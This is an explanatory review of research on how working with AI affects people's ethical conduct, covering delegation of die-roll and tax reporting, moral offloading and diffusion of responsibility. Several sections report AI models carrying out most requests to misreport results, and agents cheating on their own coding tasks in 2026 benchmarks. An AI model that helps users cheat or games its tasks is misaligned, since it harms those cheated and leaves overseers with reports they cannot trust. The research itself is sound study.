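# How working alongside well-behaved AI changes people's own ethical conduct

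## The question and how ethical conduct is measured

Many people now work alongside AI systems that draft, check, advise and act. Some of these systems are well-behaved, meaning that they usually act honestly, avoid harm and decline unethical requests, and that their human colleagues see them this way. Psychologists, economists and computer scientists have begun to study how working with machines affects people's own ethical conduct, which is what a person does when honesty, fairness or care for others requires a sacrifice. Conduct differs from attitudes, which a person can report without sacrificing anything.

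Suppose a loan officer decides which small-business applications her bank refuses, and an AI system reads her refusals before they go out. It reliably flags the unfair ones, such as one where she misread an applicant's irregular income. She has come to regard the system as fair, with good reason. Before it arrived, she used to reread doubtful files at the end of the day, because a wrong refusal could close somebody's shop and nobody else would notice the mistake. She may now reread fewer of them, or she may reread more, because the flags have taught her what to look for or because she dislikes being corrected.

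### Three outcomes that come apart

The bank's managers will probably look at team output, which is the ethical quality of the final decisions, regardless of who deserves the credit. The officer's own contribution is the number of unfair refusals she would catch if no flag appeared. Carry-over is the change in her conduct that persists when she works without the AI, for instance during an outage or in her next job.

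An invented example shows how these can diverge. Suppose that 100 of the officer's draft refusals are unfair and that, working alone, she catches 60 of them on rereading. The AI catches 90. She would once have caught about six of the ten it misses, but she now rereads so little that she catches two. Together they catch 92, far more than she did alone, but her own contribution has shrunk by two thirds. If the AI then goes offline and she catches only 40 of the next 100, the decline has carried over to her work without it. A manager who tracked only the number of unfair refusals issued would have seen only improvement until the outage.

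Experiments often measure the output of a person and an AI as a team. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), for example, compares parole decisions that participants made unassisted, with an AI, and with an AI plus explanations of its biases. This design suits a parole board that wants fairer decisions, but a gain in the team's fairness could come from the person, the AI or both.

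There is some evidence from outside ethics that people perform differently with and without AI help. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD synthesis in which several studies found that people did better at a task while they had generative AI. When they lost access, the advantage disappeared, and sometimes they did worse. This is only an analogy for ethical conduct, because it is an open question whether care for others behaves like skill at a task.

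Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, derive a similar split mathematically, for a population rather than a person. In their model, some people would like to cooperate but hold back because they cannot tell whom to trust. An AI that visibly rules out exploiting the other side lets them commit to cooperating, and cooperation rises. Selfish people then exploit those who have committed, earn more, and become a larger share of the population, though nobody's values change. A bank could see the same pattern if its careful officers left and its careless ones stayed, which is a reason to follow the same people over time rather than compare yearly averages.

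### Compared with what?

A claim that the AI has made the officer less careful depends on a comparison with what she would have done otherwise, and several comparisons are possible. Comparing her with an officer who works alone gives the total effect of introducing the AI, including effects unrelated to ethics, such as a lighter workload. Comparing her with an officer whose human colleague flags the same refusals shows whether it matters that the helper is a machine. A comparison with a neutral tool that is equally accurate, but that nobody thinks of as principled, isolates the effect of the AI's good character. A badly behaved AI gives a dramatic but ambiguous contrast, since a difference could mean that the good AI improves people's conduct or that the bad one worsens it.

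*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two experiments with 4,171 American adults. Each participant played ten rounds of a cooperation game with a partner described as either a bot or a human. Each of these partners was actually a simple program that either always cooperated, always defected, chose at random, or copied the participant's last move. Each participant then played with a new partner who was a real person.

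People whose first partner had always cooperated were more likely to cooperate with the newcomer than people whose first partner had chosen at random, with odds 1.86 times as high in one experiment and 1.60 times as high in the other. But people who believed their first partner was a bot were less likely to cooperate with the newcomer than people who believed it was human, with odds 0.48 and 0.74 times as high. The size of this reduction did not depend detectably on how the partner had played. So a cooperative bot improves later conduct relative to a bot that acts at random, but worsens it relative to a human who acts the same way. The 0.48 should be treated with some caution, because people in that experiment who had played with a bot also doubted more often that the newcomer was real. In the other experiment, which removed this difference in suspicion, the reduction was smaller but still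 present. Neither experiment had a group that skipped the opening game, so neither shows how a cooperative bot compares with no partner at all.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) pooled 146 studies in which people dealt with either an artificial agent or a human who performed equally well. It reports differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. People behaved less prosocially towards agents (*g* = −0.65) and showed less moral engagement, which covers moral acts, intentions and feelings of guilt (*g* = −0.38). Trusting behaviour hardly differed (*g* = −0.02). The pooled studies end in 2024, before today's agents, and the gap may differ between countries. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* contrasts players in Japan and the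 United States. Still, when a study compares an AI colleague with a human one, people will tend to show less prosocial behaviour and moral engagement towards the AI for reasons unrelated to its ethics.

One field experiment tested the neutral tool in a setting close to the loan officer's own job. Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, worked with a Colombian bank whose committees decide on loans to small firms. Over four months in eight branches, they randomly assigned each application to one of three procedures. The committee saw no credit score, saw the score from the start, or made a provisional decision and saw the score immediately after. Scores made committees spend more time on each application, and the share of applications that ended without a decision fell by more than 40%. When the score came last, three quarters of the increase in decisions happened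 before anyone saw it, so expecting a score was enough to make people work harder.

The loan officer's AI also comes in after she has decided, so a similar expectation could make her more careful. But unlike the score, which did not repair the committee's mistakes, a system that catches unfair refusals provides a safety net. Still, if a plain number can raise effort this much, a rise in effort alongside a principled AI does not prove that its principles contributed.

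### What the common measures can show

The standard laboratory test of honesty is the die-roll task. In *Lies in Disguise*, Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi (2008) had students in Zurich roll a die in private and report the number. They paid one Swiss franc per point for a reported 1 to 5, and nothing for a 6. Researchers can't tell whether any one person lied, but they can estimate how many in the group did. Nobody gains by falsely reporting a 6, and an honest person rolls one a sixth of the time, so six times the share of reported 6s estimates the share of honest people. The estimate was 39%. About 20% lied as much as they could, and many others inflated their number without claiming the top payment.

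Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, note that behaviour in the task predicts fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling. In their version, with ten rolls worth up to six US cents each, 95% of the people who reported for themselves were honest, and honesty fell when people handed the reporting to a machine. An honesty rate is meaningful only when compared with a control group from the same experiment. The 39% and 95% rates come from experiments with different stakes and different ways of counting honest reports, because Köbis and colleagues could check each report against the roll. *The Truth About Lies* (2019), a meta-analysis of 565 honesty experiments by Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig, cites evidence that people lie less when the experimenter can observe the true result.

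Gerlach and colleagues also point out that cheating in the die-roll task has no clear victim, since the extra money usually comes from the experimenter. The loan officer's lapses do have victims. When Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi made lies cost another participant money, lying fell only slightly. Gerlach and colleagues also found substantial signs of publication bias (the tendency for striking results to be published more often than dull ones) in almost every measure of dishonesty, so the published record probably exaggerates some effects.

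Generosity needs a different measure, such as the dictator game, in which one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another, who has no say. Because the recipient cannot retaliate, the game is a fairly clean measure of concern for others. It is less clean when the recipient is a machine, because a player may keep the money only because they think software has no use for it. To test whether an AI has changed someone's generosity, the experimenter should have the person interact with the AI first and then play the game with a human recipient.

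Harrell and Traeger's experiments use the prisoner's dilemma to measure cooperation under temptation. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each receives the reward *R* if both cooperate and *P* if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation payoff *T* and the cooperator receives *S*. The game requires *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*, so in a single round defecting always gives a player a higher payoff, yet both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

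It is tempting to read defection as selfishness, and Ao and Wu show why that can be wrong. Take a player who gets an extra satisfaction *b* from mutual cooperation, large enough that *R* + *b* > *T*. If she thinks that the other player will cooperate with probability *p*, cooperating is worth *p*(*R* + *b*) + (1 − *p*)*S* to her and defecting *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*. She therefore cooperates only when *p* is at least

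(*P* − *S*) / (*R* + *b* − *T* + *P* − *S*).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for *T*, *R*, *P* and *S*, and *b* = 3, the threshold is one half. The same woman, with the same values, cooperates if she thinks the other player is 60% likely to cooperate and defects if she thinks the likelihood is 40%. Experiments that use the game should ask players what they expect of each other, because defection can reflect either their values or their expectations. An AI that is known always to cooperate removes this ambiguity, since nobody needs to defect against it out of fear.

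Counting missed errors is the measure closest to ordinary work. The experimenter uses cases with known answers, some of which the AI gets wrong, and counts how many mistakes the person lets through. The count measures conduct on the job but not the reason for it. A person may miss an unfair refusal because they are tired, because they don't care, or because they sensibly decided to spend their time elsewhere. Missing it amounts to complacency only if the person checks less than the AI's actual error rate warrants. Recording the time spent on each file, as Paravisini and Schoar did, helps separate a lack of effort from a lack of skill.

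Finally, many studies ask people to judge imagined or described events. This method is cheap and can cover situations that no laboratory could stage. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), participants rated immoral events from 1 to 9 and then talked with a chatbot instructed to push low ratings up and high ratings down. The ratings measure judgement, which participants can change without giving anything up. People can also state an intention without having to act on it. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), people were somewhat more willing to buy athletic shoes when an AI rather than a human monitored the ethics of their manufacture (4.88 against 4.53 on average). This suggests that people can accept an AI as a guardian of ethics, but it doesn't show how they behave once they have one.

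### From bad machines to good ones

Much of the research on AI and human morals began with the worry that machines would make people behave worse. In *Bad machines corrupt good morals*, Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) reviewed how this might happen and identified four roles that machines can play. A role model affects people who watch it and infer what is normal. An adviser recommends a course of action. A partner acts with a person for shared gain, and a delegate acts on the person's behalf. They judged partners and delegates more dangerous because these let people profit from wrongdoing while still feeling good about themselves.

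It also observed that many of these fears would go away if algorithms never caused harm. If we assume that a well-behaved AI causes none, each role raises a different question.

An AI that sets a good example might improve people's conduct, but only if they take cues from machines. The review found that adults mostly did not, though its evidence covered only non-moral behaviour. Later work on moral judgement suggests that they do. In *Moral conformity in a digital world*, Bocian, Gonidis and Everett (2024) put 138 people among virtual-reality avatars and found that they gave up their private judgement of someone's character 28% of the time, whether they thought humans or AI controlled the avatars. A good AI adviser could influence people in a similar way, but someone who always receives sound advice also has less occasion to work out the answer.

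A well-behaved AI partner will not join in a fraud, but people may exploit it. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) warns that if rules require AI systems to cooperate with every user, exploiting them may become the norm. A well-behaved AI delegate refuses dishonest instructions, which prevents the harm of most concern in the 2021 review. But people may stop asking whether their instructions are honest, because the AI will object to dishonest ones.

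Measures of team output are poorly suited to detecting whether a well-behaved AI has damaged a person's ethical conduct. Any such damage lies in what the person has stopped doing, and the joint record of the person and the AI may still be spotless. With a badly behaved AI, the damage shows up in what the two do together.

### Ranking the evidence

Few experiments put the question directly, so most of the evidence on each mechanism is indirect to some degree. From most to least direct, it falls into five grades:

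1. Experiments that vary how ethical an AI appears, hold its usefulness constant, and measure what people then do at some cost to themselves. The best would also measure conduct after the AI has gone.
2. Experiments that vary how a machine behaves without presenting it as principled. Harrell and Traeger's work belongs here: a bot that always cooperates is well-behaved in a thin sense, but players had no reason to credit it with honesty or care.
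3. Experiments that compare a machine with a human, or with no help, and leave its ethics out of the picture, such as most of those that Zhou and colleagues pooled.
4. Studies of judgements, intentions and imagined scenarios, even when the AI in them is explicitly moral.
5. Analogies from human groups, for example findings that people slacken in teams or excuse themselves after a colleague's good deed.

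Formal models and philosophical arguments supply hypotheses for such experiments to test. They still make up most of the work on moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgement through lack of practice. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found that conceptual and narrative reviews dominate the literature.

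## Handing a moral choice to an AI

Delegation means having an agent, human or machine, carry out a task on one's behalf, and the person who delegates is the principal. The loan officer delegates when she has software print and post her refusal letters, though she may feel no less answerable for what they say. Moral offloading means leaving a moral choice, or the check on it, to someone or something else in order to bear less of its burden. The officer offloads if she passes the borderline files to the AI because she would rather not be the one who closes somebody's shop. An observer may not be able to tell delegation from offloading, so experimenters have to infer the motive from when people hand over a choice and how they behave once they have that option.

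### Why an intermediary might make cheating easier

The usual argument that delegation encourages dishonesty rests on three premises:

1. Cheating has a cost even when nobody will catch it, because people want to see themselves as honest.
2. Acting through an intermediary lowers that cost, because someone or something else does the deed.
3. A vague instruction lowers it further, because the principal never has to spell out the dishonest act.

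If the premises hold, a person who would not lie for a certain sum of money may still get it by giving an AI vague instructions. In *Tempted to cheat?*, an interview published by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, two researchers compare telling someone exactly how to lie on a tax form with telling them to minimise the tax bill and ignoring how they do it. The second request leaves room for excuses, which economists call moral wiggle room. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) describes it as ambiguity that makes it hard for anyone, including the person concerned, to trace that person's behaviour to a selfish intention.

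Whether a dishonest request is carried out also depends on who or what receives it. A person may refuse because they would feel guilty about complying and often have little to gain from it. These reasons don't apply to a machine without safeguards.

### Four ways to report a die roll

Köbis and colleagues tested these premises with the die-roll task. All 597 participants in their first study saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35. An honest report earned 35 cents and ten sixes earned 60, so a participant could gain at most 25 cents by cheating. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had to leave the reporting to a simple algorithm, and each group instructed it in a different way.

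| What the participant did | What counted as honest | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| Reported each roll in person | Every report matched the roll | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each of the six possible rolls | Every rule was to report the true number | About 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of past reports to train the algorithm | Choosing the set in which reports matched rolls | About 50% |
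| Set a seven-notch dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | Setting the dial fully to accuracy | About 15% |

In a second study, with 801 people, participants in the last three groups could report for themselves if they preferred. About half delegated, and their honesty was almost the same as in the first study.

The researchers had not expected honesty to fall when people wrote explicit rules. A rule such as "if the die shows 1, report 6" leaves nothing vague, so they thought writing it would feel much like lying in person. Honesty still fell from 95% to 75%, which supports the second premise separately from the third. The further falls to 50% and 15% are consistent with the third.

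The fall in honesty is real, but the figure for the dial probably overstates it. Six of the dial's seven settings counted as at least partly dishonest, and a participant could reasonably think that being offered a profit setting meant they were allowed to use it. Still, relabelling the ends of the dial made no difference, and the pattern held when the researchers compared the numbers people reported instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

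Two other results fit the argument less well. The researchers predicted that more people would delegate when the interface gave them deniability, but about half did so whichever interface they had. People used vagueness when it was available but did not seem to seek it out. The researchers also asked participants about guilt, responsibility and other moral feelings, and found no clear pattern in the answers. So they inferred the reduced moral discomfort from behaviour and have yet to observe it directly.

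### Asking in plain language

Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary sentences. Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for a chatbot and for a human agent, and later state what they had wanted each to report. About a quarter of the instructions aimed at some cheating, close to the rate when people set explicit rules. People did not ask the chatbot to cheat significantly more than the human. In this task, using an intermediary may matter more than whether it is a machine.

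The result was slightly different in a tax task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income. The Red Cross received 35% of the declared amount, so cheating now took money from a charity. On average, participants intended the machine to declare 82.9% of their income and the human agent to declare 85.0%. The difference was small but statistically reliable, and the researchers point out that two percentage points would add up to a lot for a tax authority.

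Human and machine agents differed much more in how often they carried out the instructions. The researchers recruited 975 people to act as agents in the die-roll task and paid them a bonus for matching the principal's wishes. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that these people carried out 42% of the requests for full cheating, while OpenAI's GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax task the figures were 26% and 61%. Human agents still refused more often when they were given the instructions written for machines. So even if people make the same requests, replacing a human agent with an obedient machine more than doubles the cheating that is carried out.

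Köbis and colleagues tested whether three differently worded reminders could make four models less obedient. The first said that dishonesty and harm violate fairness and integrity, and the second that misreporting a die roll is a form of dishonesty. The third was a ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They placed each reminder either in the system prompt, which holds an operator's standing instructions, or at the end of the user's message.

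Without a reminder, Meta's Llama 3.3 complied with 79% of requests for full cheating, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98%. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was mostly honest under every reminder. The other three still cheated in most cases unless the flat ban appeared at the end of the user's message. This placement is impractical because a user who wants to cheat has no reason to type the ban, and an operator would need a separate one for every task. The models complied less often in the tax task, perhaps because tax evasion is a familiar kind of wrongdoing, but the flat ban in the user's message again worked best.

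One supplementary experiment in the same paper is more relevant to well-behaved AI because it varied how honest the agents appeared. Participants saw several agents' past die-roll reports and chose one agent to report for them. Honest reporting would cost participants money, and they preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. They were also more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. If people can choose among AI systems at work, the most principled one may lose the users whose requests it would have refused.

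More reassuringly, 74% of participants in the natural-language studies said, after trying both, that they would rather do such a task themselves in future than delegate it to an AI. The preference was strongest among honest participants, but most of those who cheated shared it.

### Are newer models still so obedient?

The four models date from 2023 and 2024. In 2026 tests, their successors differed widely in how often they cheated on their own assignments, but these tests did not measure whether the models would help a user cheat. *CheatBench* (2026) compared nine AI agents. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating rate, at 11.2%, and Grok 4.7 had the highest, at 77.9%. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a similar line to the task reduced cheating but did not end it, much like the reminders in the die-roll study.

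Some of the change has been abrupt. *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) followed 44 model versions. GPT-5 cheated in all 60 of its test episodes, while GPT-6.1 Sol, released about a year later, cheated in none. Claude Sonnet 5 cheated in 80% of episodes, and Claude Opus 5, released the next month, cheated in 1.7%. But newer models are not always more honest. On matched tasks in *CheatBench*, GPT-5 cheated less than the later GPT-5.6 Sol.

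A user may also misjudge which kind of model they have if they rely on its answers about ethics. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tested several models on written dilemmas and then on coding tasks that had no honest solution. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the dishonest shortcut in none of 200 dilemmas but cheated in 103 of 120 coding episodes. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 avoided the shortcut in both tests.

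So working alongside an AI that refuses requests is now a realistic possibility, although whether a particular office has one depends on the model and the task. The evidence on what people ask machines to do is less dated than the evidence on what the machines do, because it concerns human behaviour. That behaviour may still change as people learn what to expect.

### A hard choice with nothing to gain

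People may hand over a moral choice because it is unpleasant to make, not only because they want to cheat for money. Hüholt and Szech studied one such unpleasant choice in two experiments with more than 5,600 people, who had no money of their own at stake.

Each participant could direct a real donation. By default, $5 would go to the Against Malaria Foundation for a mosquito net that protects one child. The participant could instead send $7 to Helen Keller International to provide vitamin A for seven children. Both charities prevent child deaths, and the researchers carried out the choices of one participant in ten. Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision and never learn the result. Half could delegate to an AI, and the rest to another participant, whose own choice would then count for both of them.

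In the first experiment, with 800 people who were mostly students, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to the human. In the second, with broader German and American samples, the rates were 27.8% and 18.3%. These results run against much earlier research, in which people disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech argue that people's preferences shift when they have to make the decision themselves.

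Indifference probably does not explain all of the delegation. In the second experiment, 41.0% of people who found the choice very difficult delegated it, compared with 16.8% of those who found it very easy. The choice was hypothetical for half of the participants. When real children stood to benefit, delegation to the AI rose from 25.9% to 29.7%, while delegation to the human fell from 20.7% to 15.9%. People seem to have felt that they should not hand a serious decision to a stranger, but felt this less strongly about an AI.

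People who delegated also reported feeling less responsible, especially when they delegated to an AI. This is only a correlation, as Hüholt and Szech acknowledge, and people who already felt less responsible may have been more willing to delegate.

The human delegate in the experiments was an anonymous participant with no special competence, so the results show only that people prefer an AI to a stranger. A respected colleague or an ethics committee might have attracted as many people as the AI did, or more. This makes the results less relevant to someone like a loan officer, who can ask a colleague.

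### How belief in a principled AI could become an excuse

Hüholt and Szech also asked participants to rate AI's ability to make moral decisions, on a scale from 1 to 5. When the delegate was an AI, the average rating was 2.81 if the donation was real and 2.63 if it was hypothetical. When the delegate was a human, it was 2.47 in both cases. Participants were randomly assigned to these situations, so the groups should have started with similar opinions of AI. The researchers conclude that people thought better of the AI because they wanted a reason to leave the decision to it.

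The difference is small, at 0.17 standard deviations, and the higher average is still below the midpoint of the scale, so people became less doubtful about AI's moral ability but not confident in it. A more innocent explanation may be that people who face a real choice think harder about what an AI might contribute. But participants' reasons for delegating suggest that the AI gave them a more respectable justification for handing over the choice. In the first experiment, 44% of those who chose the AI said that it would make a better decision, compared with 4% of those who chose a human. Participants more often said they wanted to hand over responsibility when they chose a human (44%) than when they chose the AI (19%).

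None of the participants had grounds to claim that the AI would decide better. The researchers told them nothing about how it worked, and it was a neural network trained to imitate other participants' choices. But a loan officer whose AI has caught dozens of unfair refusals can leave it a painful case and tell herself, truthfully, that it is fairer than she is. People don't have to deceive themselves to use this excuse with a principled AI, so it may be harder to notice.

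The reviewer's reason for deferring to the AI may also be sound. If the AI judges borderline files better than she does, applicants gain when she defers to it. Her trust would suggest offloading if it varied with her convenience, for example if she trusted the AI more on the files she dreads than on the files she enjoys, or deferred to it on a type of case where she had seen it fail.

There are two reasons to doubt that an AI's good character makes offloading worse. First, Hüholt and Szech cite earlier work in which people who had to choose for others cared more about passing on the responsibility than about the delegate's expertise. If so, a principled delegate has no special appeal. Second, wiggle room depends on ambiguity, and a published record of the AI's errors removes some of that ambiguity. An officer who knows that the AI misses one unfair refusal in ten cannot easily tell herself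 that it catches them all. However, Hüholt and Szech expect that reassuring people about an AI's quality would increase delegation, and they call their own figures a lower bound. Their experiments did not vary the AI's character, so they cannot show whether good character makes offloading worse.

### Keeping more of the money

Either option in the donation experiments did some good, whereas Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, studied a choice between benefiting oneself and benefiting someone else. Participants in a dictator game had $10 to divide and could have ChatGPT make the transfer by giving the recipient a code needed to collect the money. Although this took considerably longer than making the transfer directly, about 35% of participants chose it.

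Those who involved ChatGPT gave significantly less. Participants chose whether to involve it, and the most likely to do so were the prosocial ones, who would normally give more than others. This self-selection should have raised transfers in the group that involved ChatGPT, so it doesn't seem to explain why they gave less. Tontrup and Sprigman's explanation is that generous people have the most to gain from offloading, because keeping the money troubles them more. People who thought ChatGPT bore more responsibility for the transfer were also more likely to involve it.

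A control group followed the same procedure with a plain computer program instead of ChatGPT. Comparing the groups separates the effect of an apparent moral agent from the effect of putting any software between giver and recipient. ChatGPT only executed the transfer, so its opinions could not have had any influence. A person can apparently rely on an AI's moral standing even when the AI has no decision to make.

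The result is about generosity, and keeping the whole $10 breaks no rule. It also only partly tests the effect of an AI's good character, because ChatGPT seems more like an agent than a plain program does, whatever people think of its principles. A direct test would offer participants two equally capable assistants and describe only one as scrupulous.

### When acting through a machine makes people kinder

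Other experiments suggest the opposite. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, found that people programmed vehicles to cooperate more than they themselves did when driving. According to the Army Research Laboratory's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making* (2019), the researchers, whose experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, had expected machines to make people more selfish.

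Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans played a version of the prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. Whenever their simulated car stopped, they could run the air conditioning for their own comfort or turn it off to save energy, which was better for everyone. Half decided at each of ten stops, and half programmed the car beforehand. Those who programmed the car turned the air conditioning off more often, regardless of how selfish they rated themselves. In later experiments, the difference persisted when people could change their minds at any time, and whether the other players were cooperative or competitive. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also reports that people cooperated more when they programmed their choices in advance.

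An intermediary helped here but made people less honest about dice, and vagueness explains only part of the difference. The choice between air conditioning on and off is explicit, so programming the car gave nobody deniability. But the die-roll rules were explicit too, and honesty still fell by 20 percentage points.

The effect of programming on temptation seems more important. De Melo and colleagues found that programming made the short-term reward less salient. Someone who plans ahead doesn't face that reward again at every stop, as a driver does. In the die-roll task, planning ahead gives no such distance from the money. A participant writing six rules can see what each dishonest entry is worth, and can secure the gain for all ten rolls at once instead of lying repeatedly.

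The two tasks also differ in how much behavior can change. When 95% of people report honestly on their own, an intermediary can hardly make them more honest. Cooperation in a social dilemma usually starts lower and can move in either direction. Running the air conditioning is inconsiderate but isn't a lie, so it probably harms people's self-image less, and an intermediary has less of that harm to remove.

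It is less clear whether the type of machine matters. People may see ChatGPT as able to share the blame, while a programmed car is closer to a written plan. This difference could help explain why Tontrup and Sprigman's participants became less generous, but it does not explain the die-roll results, where even simple algorithms reduced honesty. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos et al., 2022) also concludes that results in this area depend on the context of the interaction.

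A bank could see both effects with a single AI system. Suppose a loan officer instructs the AI in advance to query every refusal based on irregular income. She has explicitly committed to a rule without the pressure of a full inbox, and de Melo and colleagues' results suggest that the rule will be fairer than the decisions she makes late on a Friday. If she instead tells the AI to keep losses down, her instruction is much more like the profit dial. An experiment could distinguish between the explanations by having people fix their die-roll rules a week in advance, before they know what a dishonest report will pay.

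### When do people think a machine is principled?

People can use an AI's principles as an excuse only if they believe it has them. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* argues that people doubt AI when it decides what is right but welcome it for moral compliance, which means applying rules that somebody else has already settled. They welcome it in that role because they think a machine has nothing to gain by bending the rules.

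In one of their experiments, 299 people read about a bank that had either an AI or a human executive overseeing its ethical compliance. They suspected the AI of fewer ulterior motives (3.02 against 4.36 on a seven-point scale) and rated the bank with the AI more favourably (5.24 against 4.21). In another, some participants learned that the overseer at a shoe company had previously put profit ahead of ethical guidelines. Willingness to buy the company's shoes fell by about 1.35 points whether the overseer was an AI or a human. It remained slightly higher with the AI, and people still suspected the human executive more.

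In the last experiment, 302 people rated whether an AI or a human would produce more ethical outcomes at a clothing company, on a scale from 0 (strong preference for the human) to 100 (strong preference for the AI). The average was 46.9 in the group considering compliance with existing labour standards and 34.5 in the group considering what the standards should be, so even the compliance group leaned slightly towards the human on average. Answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 38 points in the compliance group, so many people in it must have strongly favoured the AI. When asked why, 35% of the compliance group mentioned the AI's lack of ulterior motives, compared with 18% of the standard-setting group.

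These are opinions about imagined companies, so they rank low as evidence. But they suggest that the loan officer will find it easier to believe that an AI applies the bank's fairness policy without favouritism than that it knows whether the policy is fair. She should then be most tempted to leave the decision to the AI when a case looks like routine rule-following, including when the rule fits badly and somebody needs to notice. The donation experiments show that people sometimes offload harder dilemmas too. Average confidence in the AI was also low there, but more than a quarter of people in the larger experiment still let it decide.

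### If the AI refuses

Most of these experiments used machines that followed instructions, and participants often knew this. In Köbis and colleagues' natural-language studies, the people delegating the task watched a short video before writing their instructions. It showed the chatbot carrying out honest, partly dishonest and fully dishonest requests. The results therefore show what share of people asked for cheating when they expected the chatbot to comply.

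An AI that refuses would reduce the number of dishonest reports, but its effect on the people delegating to it is harder to predict. Some would stop asking, either because asking is pointless or because a refusal makes them recognize that the request is dishonest. Others would cheat without the AI. The 95% honesty rate among people who reported for themselves suggests that this group would be small, at least with 25 cents at stake. The rest could look for a more compliant system, as the participants who preferred dishonest agents did.

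A well-behaved AI given a vague goal such as "maximize profit" should take it to mean profit within the rules, and report the dice correctly. The principal then gets an honest result without having asked for honesty. It is unknown whether people who got used to this would give equally careless instructions to a less scrupulous system, or to a junior colleague who takes them literally. An AI that asked what the principal meant would at least remove the principal's ability to deny what they intended.

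Refusal matters much less to the other findings. An honest AI would have no reason to decline to choose between two good charities, unless its designers wanted it to hand moral dilemmas back to the user. It would also have no reason to block a legal transfer of $2 out of $10. People will probably keep offloading such choices when machines are principled rather than obedient, and an AI's reputation for fairness may well encourage them to. The benefit that de Melo and colleagues found should also persist, because a well-behaved AI has no reason to refuse a cooperative instruction.

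Researchers have not yet tested how people's requests change once they know the AI has standards. An experimenter could give one group an obedient agent and another an agent that refuses to misreport, tell each group which it has, and record what they ask for. Both groups could then report a final set of die rolls themselves, which would show whether either agent had changed how honestly people report on their own.

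## Feeling less responsible, and being held responsible

A person's sense of responsibility can weaken even when they haven't deliberately delegated a choice to avoid guilt. They can feel less responsible because someone else could also act or be held answerable, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility.

The classic demonstration is Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). Students at New York University sat alone in separate rooms and talked over an intercom about the problems of college life. The other voices were recordings, including one of a person who seemed to have a seizure. Some students believed only they could hear it, while others believed one or four more people were listening. By the time the victim's voice cut off, about two minutes in, 85% of those who thought they were alone had gone for help, compared with 62% of those who thought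 there was one other listener and 31% of those who thought there were four.

The students who stayed in their rooms were still concerned. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Students who knew that others were listening told the researchers that this had not affected them, so people may not notice when their sense of duty weakens.

Darley and Latané also calculated the victim's chance of getting help. If each of *n* listeners helps with probability *P*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − *P*)^*n*. With five listeners who each have a 31% chance of helping, the victim's chance is 84%, almost the same as the 85% with a single listener, although the help arrives later. Each person is much less likely to help, but the group's overall result barely changes. Similarly, a loan officer's own contribution can shrink while her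 team's output looks healthy.

They suggested three reasons for holding back. Several people share the duty to help, they also share any blame for not helping, and somebody else may already be dealing with the problem. The students could only guess what the other listeners were doing. But the loan officer knows that the AI reads every refusal, so she is usually right when she assumes it will catch a mistake.

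In one small variation, the other listener claimed to be a premedical student who worked in a hospital emergency ward. All five students who heard him reported the seizure. This result doesn't suggest that a competent bystander discourages others from helping, though five people are too few to settle the question.

### Before, during and after

The word "responsibility" covers at least three things that need not change together. Duty here means the officer's feeling, before she acts, that it is her job to reread a doubtful file. Felt control, which psychologists call the sense of agency, is her impression while she works that the outcome depends on her. Blame is what she accepts, or what others assign to her, after a wrong refusal comes to light.

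Duty is most closely connected to ethical conduct, because it affects whether she opens the file again. But experiments with artificial partners have mostly measured control and blame.

### A partner that could step in

*Working with an Online Artificial Partner* (Le, Burke and Bayliss, 2026) studied people's sense of control with an online game. Participants watched a circle grow and could stop it by pressing the space bar. They lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the most if the circle turned red. They played some rounds alone and others with a partner called Bobby, a program shown as a smiling emoji that could also stop the circle. Bobby stepped in on 30% of rounds, and only after the circle had passed 80% of its full size.

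After each round, participants rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. The researchers analysed 123 people in one experiment and 102 in another, leaving out rounds in which the participant had not acted. In the first experiment, ratings averaged 68.7 when people played alone and 63.5 when they played with Bobby. In the second, the averages were 71.6 and 62.0. People felt less in control with Bobby even though they had pressed the same key with the same effect. When Bobby could only watch, the average was 69.7, not reliably different from playing alone. A partner apparently reduces people's sense of control only if it can act.

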